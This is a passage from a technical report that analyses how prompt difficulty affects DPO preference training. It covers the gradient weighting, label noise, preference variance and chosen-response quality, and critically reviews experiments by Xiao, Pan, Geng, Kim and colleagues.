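Xiao and colleagues also compared their measured difficulty scores with GPT-4o's ratings. They took 200 prompts from each quarter of the ranking and numbered the quarters from 1 (easiest) to 4 (hardest). GPT-4o rated the difficulty of each prompt from 1 to 10, and they grouped its ratings into four equal bins. The quarter and the bin matched for more than 85% of the 800 prompts.

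The 85% match is surprisingly high. If two sets of scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.7, they put only about half of the prompts in the same quarter. Matching on 85% would take a correlation of about 0.98. GPT-4o's ratings would therefore have to agree with the Skywork ranking much more closely than the scores from the second reward model, ArmoRM, did, even though ArmoRM scored actual answers.

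Xiao and colleagues do not publish the instruction they gave GPT-4o or explain how they divided ten ratings into four equal bins. They may have counted neighbouring bins as a match. With a correlation of 0.7, this would give agreement of nearly 90%, close to the reported figure, but they do not describe the check that way. Until someone repeats the check, the safest conclusion is that GPT-4o's ratings and the mean reward broadly agree on this sample.

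### Pass rate

For some tasks, a program can check the answer, so no reward model is needed. A maths problem may have a known final answer, and a programming task may come with tests. The pass rate is the share of a model's sampled answers that pass. For example, a model that solves a problem in 3 of 10 attempts has a pass rate of 30%. A lower pass rate means the prompt is harder for that model.

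A pass rate of 30% means the same for a geometry problem as for a sorting function, whereas a mean reward of 4 means little on its own. Checking responses with a program also catches failures that a reward model may miss. If a prompt asks for a twenty-word sentence about rain without the letter "e", a fluent 19-word sentence containing an "e" might earn a high reward, but a program would always reject it.

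Pass rates have problems too. An estimate from 10 attempts is rough. A problem that the model solves half the time will give between three and seven passes in about 89% of cases, and a more extreme result in the rest. Incomplete tests let bad code through, and a model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question. Above all, most prompts in a general preference dataset, such as a request for a wedding speech, have no answer that a program can check. A developer who relied on pass rates would be left mainly with maths, code and formatting instructions, and would have changed the subjects of the dataset before selecting any prompts by difficulty.

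### Why the two measures can disagree

In the November study, reward scores tended to rise with judged difficulty, whereas Xiao and colleagues define a prompt as difficult when its answers score low. If this pattern also held for answers from the model in training, many prompts labelled "hard" would rank as easy by mean reward. The two studies could then favour many of the same prompts under opposite labels.

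An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose a judge grades four prompts, and a model answers each one five times.

| Prompt | Judged difficulty | Five reward scores | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove that the square root of 2 is irrational. | hard | 9, 8, 9, 7, 7 | 8 |
| Plan a week of vegetarian dinners for two for under £40. | medium | 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 | 3 |
| Make it better. | easy | −3, −1, −4, −2, 0 | −2 |
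| What is the capital of Australia? | very easy | 4, 4, 5, 3, 4 | 4 |

The proof is the hardest prompt by the judge's grades but the easiest by mean reward, because it appears in many textbooks and the model reproduces it well. "Make it better" requires no special knowledge, so the judge grades it as easy, but every answer scores badly because there is no text to improve. The Spearman correlation between the two difficulty rankings is −0.4. A developer who wanted the harder half of the prompts would choose the proof and the dinners if they used the judge's grades, or the dinners and "Make it better" if they used mean reward.

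Now suppose a weaker model answers the same prompts with the same results, except that it gets the proof wrong and averages 1 instead of 8. The judge's grades stay the same, but the proof becomes the second-hardest prompt by mean reward, and the correlation changes from −0.4 to 0.4.

The source of the answers may explain part of the real conflict. Xiao and colleagues scored answers from the model they were about to train, whereas Djuhera and colleagues scored the answers already in the datasets, many of which came from stronger models. A strong model can do well on a hard prompt, so its rewards need not fall as difficulty rises, though it is less clear why they should rise. UltraFeedback's builders chose models at random, so hard prompts were not systematically given to stronger models. In a merged collection such as TuluDPO, the builders may have used stronger models for the more technical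 parts. Testing this explanation would require scoring both kinds of answers to the same prompts with the same reward model, which neither team did.

The mix of subjects could also make rewards rise with difficulty. In the June study, almost all scores for single-turn maths and programming answers in the Tulu data were non-negative, and most were between about 1 and 3. Scores for creative writing and requests for advice had a long tail that reached −12. If the judge tends to label maths and code as hard because they require specialised knowledge, hard prompts will have higher rewards even if difficulty lowers the reward within each subject.

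Suppose hard maths prompts average 4 and easy ones 5, while hard requests for advice average −1 and easy ones 0. Hard prompts then score one point lower than easy ones in both subjects. But if maths makes up 80% of the hard prompts and 20% of the easy ones, and advice makes up the rest, the hard prompts average 3 overall and the easy ones 1. The June data do show differences between subjects, although they are smaller for maths in SmolTalk, where scores centre on zero. This report does not test whether these differences explain the rise in the preference datasets, which would require comparing easy and hard prompts within one subject.

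Vague prompts could make the two measures disagree, as "Make it better" does in the example. Djuhera and colleagues found in June that unclear single-turn prompts generally received lower-scoring answers. The mean reward therefore labels some badly written prompts as difficult, while a judge who thinks mainly about the required knowledge may call them easy. Neither team counted how many of the prompts with the lowest mean rewards are vague rather than demanding.

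A more basic problem is that reward models usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, where anything that raises both scores equally cancels out, as with the rewards in DPO. Training on comparisons alone therefore does little to constrain how a reward model's average score differs between prompts, which is what $D(x)$ compares. A reward model that gave higher scores to anything technical could rank the answers to each prompt perfectly and still make all technical prompts look easy.

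The correlation of 0.72 between reward models suggests that these levels are not arbitrary, but the models could all tend to give higher scores to technical answers. Xiao and colleagues accept that biases in a reward model's data and training objective can affect their measure, and plan to combine reward models from different families. Djuhera and colleagues used another reward model, FsfairX, and report similar main results with an alternative reward model. This makes it less likely that one unusual reward model caused the conflict, but no one has tested whether all of them share a bias.

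In the June study, difficulty labels had almost no correlation with reward, which hints at such a bias. For single-turn samples, Djuhera and colleagues measured reward as the raw score minus the score of a baseline model's answer to the same prompt. This cancels any bonus that the reward model gives to every answer on a topic. If the rise in November came from such a bonus, the subtraction should remove it, and the June result is consistent with that. But the June study also used different datasets, and for conversations with several turns it used a scale from 0 to 5 on which nearly 90% of samples received the top score. With so little variation, a strong correlation would be unlikely whatever caused the November rise.

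GPT-4o's ratings were also judged difficulty, and prompts that it rated as hard tended to have low mean rewards. The difference between judging prompts and measuring answers therefore can't by itself explain the conflict. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct may apply different criteria for what makes a prompt hard, or they may agree and the difference may lie in the answers. Labelling the same 800 prompts with the Llama judge would help to distinguish these explanations.

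Neither team reports how many of the prompts labelled hard or very hard also fall in the lowest quarter by mean reward, so their papers don't show how much the two sets of "hard prompts" overlap. Anyone could count these prompts in UltraFeedback by recomputing the mean rewards, because both teams used its prompts and the judged labels are public.

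## How a prompt's difficulty reaches the training update

A prompt's difficulty can affect DPO only through the two answers and their ranking. We can trace this effect through the gradient of the loss, which determines how training adjusts each of the policy's weights.

### The gradient and its weight

Let the margin $M$ be the difference between the two log ratios in the loss:

$$M = h(y_c) - h(y_r), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

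Here $h(y)$ is the log ratio for response $y$. The loss on one pair is then $-\log \sigma(\beta M)$. Its derivative with respect to $M$ is $-\beta\,(1-\sigma(\beta M))$, which equals $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)$. The reference model is frozen, so only the policy's own probabilities respond to a change in $\theta$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big]$$

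Each training step moves against the gradient, and therefore along the bracketed term, which pushes the policy towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-\beta M)$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much the pair counts. In the earlier example, with $M = 5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is about 0.38. If the policy had moved equally far in the wrong direction, so that $M = -5$, the weight would be about 0.62. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor.

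At the first step, $M$ is zero for every pair, so every weight is exactly 0.5, however hard the prompt is. The updates can still differ in size because the bracket depends on the answers. Two nearly identical answers have nearly identical gradients, which almost cancel, while a long answer adds a term for every token.

Later in training, the weight decreases for pairs that the policy has learned to order as labelled and stays high for the rest. It depends only on how far the policy departs from the label, not on the prompt's difficulty itself. A pair whose answers are labelled in the wrong order may also be slow to learn and therefore keep a high weight.

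### Label noise

Hard prompts could weaken training if judges rank the answers to them less reliably. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge picks the better of two answers with probability $\sigma(g)$, where $g$ is the true reward gap. The judge gets the order wrong about 12% of the time when the gap is 2, and about 45% of the time when it is 0.2.

A wrong label pushes the policy in the wrong direction, and at the first step it does so with the same weight of 0.5 as a correct one. Take as the unit $\beta$ times the bracket, with the truly better answer in the chosen position. A correct label then moves the policy by +0.5 and a wrong one by −0.5, so the expected first update is

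$$0.5\,\sigma(g) - 0.5\,(1-\sigma(g)) = \sigma(g) - 0.5$$

The expected movement is 0.38 for a gap of 2 and 0.05 for a gap of 0.2. The second pair therefore produces about an eighth of the movement for the same amount of compute. The errors also make the movement less predictable. If the pairs all pushed in the same direction, it would take about three with a gap of 2, or about 400 with a gap of 0.2, for the expected movement to reach twice its standard error.

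Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive a more general version. The expected push on a response is proportional to the true probability that it beats its rivals minus the probability that the policy currently predicts, which starts at 0.5. For a pair with a gap of 0.2, the expected push should therefore reach zero once the policy predicts 0.55, so the policy can learn little from the pair even when the labels are averaged over many judges.

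Hard prompts lead to more labelling errors only if their answers are closer in quality or their judges are worse, and a prompt can be difficult without either being true. A proof about prime numbers can be hard to write but easy to rank above a one-line evasion. However, a judge who cannot follow two competing proofs may choose the one that sounds more confident. Such errors are not random in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes. They favour the same kind of answer across many pairs, so more data would not average them out.

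### Missing contrast

A hard prompt can also leave the developer without a good answer to put in the pair. Suppose every answer is either right or wrong, the model is right with probability $p$, and the developer samples five answers. All five are right with probability $p^5$ and all five are wrong with probability $(1-p)^5$, so the chance of getting at least one of each is

$$1 - p^5 - (1-p)^5$$

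| Success rate $p$ | Chance of a right and a wrong answer among five |
|---|---|
| 0.02 or 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 or 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 0.20 or 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.94 |

The case for medium difficulty is that a prompt the model almost always fails or almost always solves is a poor source of pairs. The same reasoning is common in reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check. *Learning from Failures* (2026) describes a method that replays prompts with moderate pass rates first, on the grounds that prompts the model always solves or always fails may contribute no gradient.

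DPO with a reward model still trains on a pair when a prompt's sampled answers are all correct or all wrong. The reward model gives five wrong answers five different scores, and the developer's software pairs the highest with the lowest. The pair starts with a weight of 0.5 like any other, although its answers may differ only in tone, length or layout. On an easy prompt, the model learns to prefer the better-written of two correct answers, which users and AlpacaEval's judge may both reward, but on a hard prompt it learns to prefer the better-written of two wrong ones. The symmetry in the table may therefore not carry over to benchmark scores.

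Sampling more answers helps somewhat. At a success rate of 0.02, going from five answers to 20 raises the chance of getting both a correct and an incorrect answer from 0.10 to 0.33. A developer can also pair a correct answer from a stronger model with one of the trained model's failures, which provides a contrast however low the trained model's success rate is.

### Preference variance

Most prompts have no single right answer, so a success rate is not available. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, proposed a measure of contrast that works for any prompt. They sample answers from the model, compute for each pair the probability that one beats the other, and take the variance of those probabilities:

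$$\mathrm{PVar}(x) = \mathrm{Var}_{\,y_i,\,y_j \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_i) - \hat r(x,y_j)\big)\big]$$

In their theory, $\hat r$ is the policy's implicit reward. In practice, they replace it with an external reward model's score and use five answers per prompt. Each pair counts in both orders, so the mean preference probability is always 0.5. The variance is 0 when all answers tie and can be at most 0.25.

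Preference variance depends on how spread out a prompt's rewards are, so it doesn't measure difficulty. In the previous section's invented rewards, the dinner plan and "Make it better" have means of 3 and −2, but both have a preference variance of about 0.13 because their rewards are equally spread out. The proof has a variance of 0.08 and the Australian capital 0.05. If answers are either right or wrong, and all answers of one kind earn the same reward, the variance is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. It peaks when $p$ is one half, which again favours medium difficulty. But Guo and colleagues' example of a high-variance prompt is "How to hack a computer?", which a model might refuse or answer with instructions, and a suitable refusal takes no rare skill.

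They prove that preference variance limits the size of a prompt's gradient:

$$\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x)\| \le 8\,\beta\,L\,\gamma\;\mathrm{PVar}(x)^{1/3}$$

Here $L$ is the maximum response length and $\gamma$ limits how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights. The proof splits the pairs into those whose preference probability is within a threshold $c$ of one half and the rest. The first group contributes at most an amount proportional to $c$. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its mean, caps the second group's share of the pairs at $\mathrm{PVar}(x)/c^2$. Choosing $c$ to minimise the total produces the cube root. The bound therefore depends only weakly on the variance, and a prompt with an eighth of the variance still has half the bound.

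The proof also leaves out the judge. It assumes that both answers are drawn at random from the policy, so either order is equally likely and the updates from near-ties cancel. At the first step, the policy predicts 0.5 for every pair, so its preference variance is zero and the bound implies a zero gradient. In practice, DPO does update the policy at that step, because a judge has already decided which answer in each pair is chosen.

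A second theorem uses the external reward model's variance instead and adds an error term. That term includes twice the largest disagreement between the reward model and the implicit reward, so a disagreement of an eighth of a point contributes 0.25, the largest possible variance. Reward scores usually differ by much more than that. The theorems therefore only loosely justify choosing prompts this way, and the experiments are better evidence.

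Guo and colleagues trained two models on each of three sets of prompts: the half with the highest preference variance, the half with the lowest, and a random half. For each prompt, they used the answer with the highest reward score as the chosen response and the one with the lowest as the rejected response. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model and prompts | Highest variance | Random | Lowest variance |
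|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

The standard errors are typically between 1 and 2 points, so the differences on UltraFeedback could be due to chance. Still, the order is the same in all four rows, and the high-variance half also came first when Guo and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01. On two other datasets, the high-variance half beat the low-variance half even when a reward model with only 1 or 3 billion parameters chose the prompts, and it also did better than prompts selected by reward gap.

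Guo and colleagues also trained Llama on only the tenth of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance, this time with the dataset's original answers and ratings. The model reached 34.3%, compared with 32.5% when trained on the full dataset. They call the ratings human annotations, although GPT-4 supplied them. They report no run on a random tenth, so some of the gain may have come from training for fewer steps rather than from the choice of prompts.

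### The quality of the chosen response

Preference variance concerns the distance between answers, but Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen response matters more. They prove that if a good answer never appears in the comparisons, a training step leaves its probability unchanged, assuming each answer's probability can be adjusted separately. Under that assumption, training on hard prompts to which the model never produces a good answer would not make good answers to them more likely. But a real network uses the same weights for all its answers, so training on one answer can make a different one more likely.

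They also work out which policy minimises the loss. If $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ are the distributions that the chosen and rejected responses come from, and the two responses are drawn independently, the best policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

When $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, everything except $\pi_c$ cancels, and the trained policy reproduces the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues infer that the model cannot become much better than those responses. But a more usual $\beta$ of 0.1 raises the ratio of chosen to rejected probability to the tenth power. If an answer is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, its reference probability is multiplied by 1,024 before rescaling, so the policy can move well beyond the typical chosen response.

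Their experiments give stronger support. Starting from the Tulu 3 fine-tuned model, they collected answers to 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and used a reward model to pick five per prompt, ranked from best to worst. When they always rejected the worst answer, changing the chosen answer from the second-worst to the best raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they always chose the best answer, changing the rejected answer from the second-best to the worst raised the win rate only from 33.6% to 36.5%.

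Improving the chosen response also widens the reward gap, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the two effects. Among pairs with gaps of about 3.5, raising the average score of the chosen responses from −5.15 to −2.98 increased the win rate by 8.7 points. Widening the gap from 1.34 to 4.51 while keeping the chosen responses identical increased the win rate by only 0.8 points.

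The ranked answers belong to the same prompts, so prompt difficulty cannot explain the gain from better chosen responses. Hard prompts could, however, lower the quality of on-policy chosen responses. A dataset of hard prompts would then perform badly because of its answers, and better answers should fix it. Xiao and colleagues tried using better answers without success, which suggests that the quality of chosen responses is not the only problem.

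Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a reason why it might not be. They started from the same Tulu 3 model and kept the prompts of its preference dataset, but replaced the answers. A 3-billion-parameter model wrote every chosen response and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote every rejected one. GPT-4o rated the new chosen responses 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for the originals. Yet the model trained on the new answers averaged 63.4 over 11 benchmarks, compared with 63.0 for the model trained on the original data and 57.2 before DPO.

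A simpler experiment shows how a model can overshoot its examples. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote about six bold section headings per answer. After DPO on pairs whose chosen response had three headings and whose rejected response had two, it wrote 81. Fine-tuning on only the chosen responses reduced the number to 4.4.

Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets from pairs of models of different sizes. Scores rose with the quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points on the five-point scale, then levelled off. Raising the quality of the chosen responses helped until they were about as good as the trained model's own answers, and made little difference after that.

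Both studies' findings may hold, but over different ranges of chosen-response quality, since Pan and colleagues' low-ranked chosen responses may have been worse than what the model could already write. Pan and colleagues also rely mainly on AlpacaEval, where their effects were largest, while Geng and colleagues average over many benchmarks. If Pan and colleagues are right, a developer using hard prompts should look for better chosen answers. If Geng and colleagues are right, the best of five on-policy answers is usually good enough, and a very hard prompt lacks a sufficiently worse answer to compare it with.

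### When hard prompts should help

The best argument for hard prompts is that, besides leaving more room for improvement, they may teach skills that transfer. The same network handles every prompt, so a model that learns to check a step in a proof or keep track of several constraints may use that skill on easier requests too. Easy training prompts may never require it. Geng and colleagues' results make the argument more plausible because they suggest that a model can improve even when the chosen answers aren't excellent. But they didn't select prompts by difficulty, and neither they nor Pan and colleagues tested whether skills learned on hard prompts transfer to easier ones.

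The argument holds only if one answer in the pair is better in the respect that makes the prompt hard. A correct proof paired with a flawed one meets this condition, but two flawed proofs that differ only in formatting do not. The judge must also be able to recognise the better answer, or the update will favour the worse answer about as often as the better one.

The answers must also suit the model being trained. Only two of Geng and colleagues' 21 datasets made the model worse than before DPO, and both paired answers from a 72-billion-parameter model with answers from another large model (32 or 14 billion). The probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid answers better than its own. A developer who uses much stronger models to answer hard prompts could have the same problem if both answers in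 a pair are strong.

Finally, the skill has to matter for the requests the developer tests the model on. Writing better proofs may raise a model's mathematics score without improving its AlpacaEval win rate.

A prompt can meet these conditions for one model but not for another. If a weaker model solves a problem 2% of the time and a better one solves it half the time, the chance that five answers include both a correct and an incorrect one is 0.10 for the weaker model and 0.94 for the better one.

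## Experiments that vary the difficulty of the prompts

We can't tell from the gradient alone whether hard prompts help. A more direct test is to train separate copies of the same model on equally sized sets of prompts that differ in difficulty, then compare their scores. Xiao and colleagues (Findings of ACL, July 2026) ran this test on the general requests in UltraFeedback. Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, ran it on instructions that they made harder by adding constraints. In both studies, hard prompts improved the model, but usually by less than easier ones did.

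### The hardest quarter of UltraFeedback

Xiao and colleagues compared the quarter of the prompts with the lowest mean reward, about 15,000, with three random samples of the same size from the other quarters. They trained each model on the best and worst of its own five answers to each prompt, as scored by the Skywork reward model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts, mean of three runs |
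|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18.10 | 24.23 | 29.53 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 17.63 | 25.96 | 28.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.75 | 34.31 | 34.76 |

The hard prompts still helped, but less than the easier ones. They raised Tulu's win rate by 6.1 points, a little over half of the 11.4-point gain from the easier prompts. For Mistral they produced about three-quarters of the gain from the easier prompts, and for Llama nearly all of it.

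The gap on Tulu is too large to be explained by chance in which easier prompts were drawn. The three runs on easier prompts scored 28.15, 29.61 and 30.83, so the lowest was almost four points above the run on hard prompts. On Mistral, the three runs on easier prompts scored within half a point of each other, and the run on hard prompts scored 2.4 points below the lowest of them. But the models trained on easier prompts also wrote longer answers, and the length correction is imperfect, so a gap of Mistral's size is weaker evidence than it looks. On Llama, the run on hard prompts scored only 0.14 points below the lowest of the others, which is not a detectable difference.

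The researchers also trained a separate model on each quarter of the ranking, and the win rate rose at every step from the hardest quarter to the easiest. If the argument for medium difficulty were right, the win rate should have peaked in the middle. The steady rise fits better with the idea that AlpacaEval's judge rewards what a model learns from two competent answers to an easy prompt.

The steady rise also suggests that vague requests such as "Make it better", which no model can answer well, are not the only problem. If they were, the bottom quarter should do badly and the other three should do about equally well. But the win rate kept rising in the upper half of the ranking, where such requests ought to be rare. They may still account for part of the gap at the bottom.

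The result is limited in two ways. Xiao and colleagues tried three values of β and report results for the lowest, 0.01, which lets the policy move far from the reference model. It is unclear whether the gap would be as large at the more usual 0.1. They also tested the model trained on the hardest quarter of prompts only on AlpacaEval 2, whose instructions were not selected for difficulty. Any improvement on demanding requests might show more clearly on Arena-Hard.

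### Leaving the hard prompts out

A developer with 61,000 prompts is unlikely to train on only a quarter of them, but might discard the hardest ones. When Xiao and colleagues dropped the hardest quarter, both Tulu and Mistral performed slightly better than when trained on the full set, and training took a quarter less computation.

Dropping prompts also means fewer training updates, which could be an advantage in itself if the full set trains the model for too long. An earlier version of the paper includes the control that this calls for. The researchers removed the hardest 30% of the prompts for Tulu and the hardest 50% for Mistral, and compared each result with removing the same number at random. They repeated the Tulu experiment with two other reward models. These are the length-controlled win rates:

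| Model and reward model | Full set | Random removal | Hardest removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, Skywork | 34.37 | 33.53 | 36.87 |
| Tulu, ArmoRM | 36.39 | 37.29 | 39.01 |
| Tulu, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 37.59 | 36.60 | 39.89 |
| Mistral, Skywork | 29.24 | 29.31 | 30.99 |

Removing the hardest prompts beat random removal in all four rows, by 1.7 to 3.3 points, so the smaller number of updates cannot explain the gain. The choice of reward model mattered about as much. On the full set, replacing Skywork with the third reward model raised Tulu's win rate by 3.2 points, while removing the hardest prompts under Skywork raised it by 2.5.

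These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Xiao and colleagues chose the cut-offs by their scores on AlpacaEval 2, the same benchmark they use to report the improvement. They tried removing 10% to 50% of the prompts for Tulu and 10% to 60% for Mistral, and kept the cut-off that scored highest. If five cut-offs were equally good and their scores differed only by noise with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score would on average be about 1.2 points above the true value. That is half of Tulu's gain over the full set and most of Mistral's gain of 1.75. The two runs with other reward models are more convincing, because they reuse the 30% cut-off and still gain 2.6 and 2.3 points.

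The results on Arena-Hard, which was not used to choose the cut-off, are less favourable. Tulu scored 39.8 with the hardest prompts removed, 39.2 with the full set and 36.2 after random removal. The corresponding scores for Mistral were 20.6, 20.1 and 19.3. Gains of about half a point over the full set are too small to count as an improvement on a benchmark of 500 prompts. The comparison with random removal is more interesting, at least for Tulu, whose score fell by three points when a random 30% of the prompts were removed but did not fall when the hardest 30% were removed. The hard prompts therefore seem to have neither helped nor harmed performance on this benchmark.

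The later version of the paper goes much further, training on only the easiest 30% of the prompts. For Tulu, this gave a length-controlled win rate of 38.89, compared with 34.37 for the full set. The researchers again tuned the cut-off on AlpacaEval 2.

This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier version, in which Tulu's win rate peaked with 30% of the prompts removed and declined as the share removed rose to 50%. Xiao and colleagues attributed the decline to the loss of useful training signal. If that were right, keeping only the easiest 30% of the prompts should have lowered the win rate further, yet it was two points above the earlier peak. If each cut-off was tested in a single run, noise could have caused the decline. The direction of the effect is better established than the best cut-off.

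Mistral's win rate of 38.01 after training on a random subset, reported in the later version, also looks wrong. It is about eight points higher than the win rate with the full set. In the earlier version, the random subset gave Mistral a raw win rate of 30.93 and a length-controlled one of 29.31. The subsets may differ in size between the two versions, but it is hard to see how discarding prompts at random could add eight points. The figure is probably a copying error. Until someone corrects or reproduces it, the earlier version's result is the more reliable control for Mistral.

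### Attempts to rescue the hard prompts

If hard prompts give worse results because of the order of training, or because their chosen responses are poor, a developer could fix the problem and keep the prompts. Xiao and colleagues tried three such fixes on Tulu. The first was to train on the prompts in order from easy to hard. The other two changed the chosen responses for the hardest prompts, either by picking them from 20 samples rather than five or by taking them from Llama-3-70B, a model with almost nine times as many parameters.

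| Change to the full training set | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.37 | 36.46 |
| Easy prompts first, hard prompts last | 33.78 | 34.84 |
| Best of 20 samples, hardest 20% of prompts | 33.64 | 36.09 |
| Best of 20 samples, hardest 40% | 33.17 | 34.47 |
| Llama-3-70B answers, hardest 20% | 34.41 | 38.05 |
| Llama-3-70B answers, hardest 40% | 26.08 | 32.96 |

None of the remedies clearly improved the length-controlled win rate. The first is a form of curriculum learning, in which models start with easy material. Its failure is not very surprising in DPO, because the model trains on existing answers and so cannot use what it learned from the easy prompts to write better answers to the hard ones. If the learning rate also falls during training, as it usually does, the hard prompts receive the smallest updates because they come last.

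Xiao and colleagues conclude from the other two failures that the model's capacity is the limit and that low-quality chosen responses are not the cause. Their experiments do not rule out low-quality responses as firmly as this conclusion implies.

Sampling 20 answers instead of five improves the chosen response only modestly. If the rewards for one prompt follow a bell curve, the best of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.9. If only 2% of answers are correct, all 20 are still wrong about two-thirds of the time, and sampling more answers may then only increase the influence of the reward model's mistakes.

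The change also affects only a fifth or two-fifths of the pairs. In Pan and colleagues' experiments with the same starting model, replacing the second-worst of five ranked answers with the best added 10.7 points, but this was a large improvement in answer quality, made for every prompt. If the effect scales with the share of prompts, making the same replacement for a fifth of them would add about two points. The effect of a smaller improvement could easily be indistinguishable from noise.

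The answers from Llama-3-70B should be a stronger test because many of them will be better than anything Tulu can write. Using them for the hardest 20% of prompts did not change the length-controlled win rate and raised the raw win rate by 1.6 points. Using them for the hardest 40% lowered the length-controlled win rate by more than eight points.

This collapse more plausibly comes from pairing answers from two different models than from a lack of capacity. The extra prompts were easier than the first 20%, and the same model handled them without trouble when it wrote both answers itself. In these pairs, every chosen response was in Llama's style and every rejected one in Tulu's, so the policy could reduce the loss by imitating Llama's style, whether or not that made an answer better. A low β would make this easier. This account doesn't explain why the first 20% did no harm, and the researchers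 did not test it. But as long as it remains possible, the experiment cannot separate the benefit of better answers from the harm of unfamiliar ones. A cleaner experiment would take both answers from Llama-3-70B, or let the reward model decide which model's answer is better for each prompt.

### Model capacity

The evidence for the capacity explanation comes from comparing models. The gap between hard and easier prompts was 5.3 points for Tulu and 0.45 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Xiao and colleagues describe as the more capable model. They infer that the gap may close once a model is strong enough.

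"Capacity" usually refers to how much a model can represent, which depends mainly on its size. The Tulu and Llama models are both fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B with 8 billion parameters, so a difference in size cannot explain why the gap closed. They differ in the training that came after the base model. The Tulu model had only been trained to imitate example answers, whereas Meta had already put Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through several rounds of preference training.

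The gap also does not shrink steadily as the starting model improves. Mistral began with a slightly lower win rate than Tulu (17.63 against 18.10), but its gap was only half as large. The three models differ in many ways, so almost any explanation for the variation in the gap would fit these results.

The hardest quarter may be less hard for Llama. Xiao and colleagues define difficulty by rank, so every model has a hardest quarter, even one that answers all the prompts well. If Llama gives decent answers to most of its lowest-ranked prompts, its pairs for those prompts will contain a good chosen response and a useful contrast, as its other pairs do. Difficulty would then still matter, but it would depend on how often the particular model succeeds, and UltraFeedback would contain too few prompts that are hard for Llama. Giving Llama harder prompts would test this explanation.

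### Adding constraints to a prompt

Kim and colleagues did roughly that, with the same starting model. They measured difficulty by the number of constraints in a prompt, using 23 types of constraint that a program can check. One of their prompts asks for a study guide to the American Revolution that opens with a given sentence, has its eighth sentence all in capitals, contains exactly seven parentheses and ends with a one-sentence summary.

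They stripped the constraints from existing instructions, such as those in IFEval, and had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write similar new ones. After removing near-duplicates, they added a random combination of four, five or six compatible constraints to each instruction, and the same model rewrote the result as natural text. This produced about 16,000 prompts at each level. Because the underlying tasks come from the same process, subject and style should differ far less between the levels than between the easy and hard prompts of an existing dataset. However, the average prompt is 71 words long with four constraints and 98 with six.

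The model being trained wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and a program counted how many constraints each answer met. The researchers also generated answers with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds an answer piece by piece and tries several continuations at each point, so that both responses in a pair have the same opening. To compare difficulty levels, they used the same number of pairs, the same number of distinct prompts and the same difference between the two responses in each pair. The chosen response always missed exactly one constraint, and the rejected response met two or three fewer than the chosen one.

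They tested the trained models on IFEval and on three new sets of about 500 prompts each, with four, five and six constraints. The new sets used IFEval's types of constraint, which do not appear in the training prompts. The table shows the percentage of answers that met every constraint. Each row for a trained model averages four runs, which cover both ways of generating answers and both margins.

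| Training prompts | IFEval | Four constraints | Five constraints | Six constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 71.7 | 27.8 | 14.2 | 7.3 |
| Four constraints | 79.3 | 38.9 | 21.6 | 14.8 |
| Five constraints | 78.6 | 38.7 | 21.5 | 14.4 |
| Six constraints | 77.5 | 37.0 | 20.5 | 13.1 |

In the first row, the success rate falls by roughly half with each added constraint, which confirms that constraints make a prompt harder for this model. All three training sets helped a good deal. The sets with four and five constraints gave nearly the same results, and the set with six gave a somewhat smaller improvement.

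The last column matters most for the argument that hard prompts teach skills that carry over to easier ones. Training on four constraints gave better results on the six-constraint test than training on six, which should at least be the best preparation for that test. In the individual runs, training on four beat training on six in 14 of 16 comparisons, and in the other two the scores differed by 0.05 points or less.

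Kim and colleagues summarise this as an advantage for prompts of "moderate difficulty". But their easiest prompts had four constraints, which makes them harder than any in IFEval, where a prompt has at most three. Without training sets of one, two or three constraints, we can't tell whether the benefit peaks at a moderate level or keeps growing as prompts get easier, as it did across the quarters of Xiao and colleagues' data.

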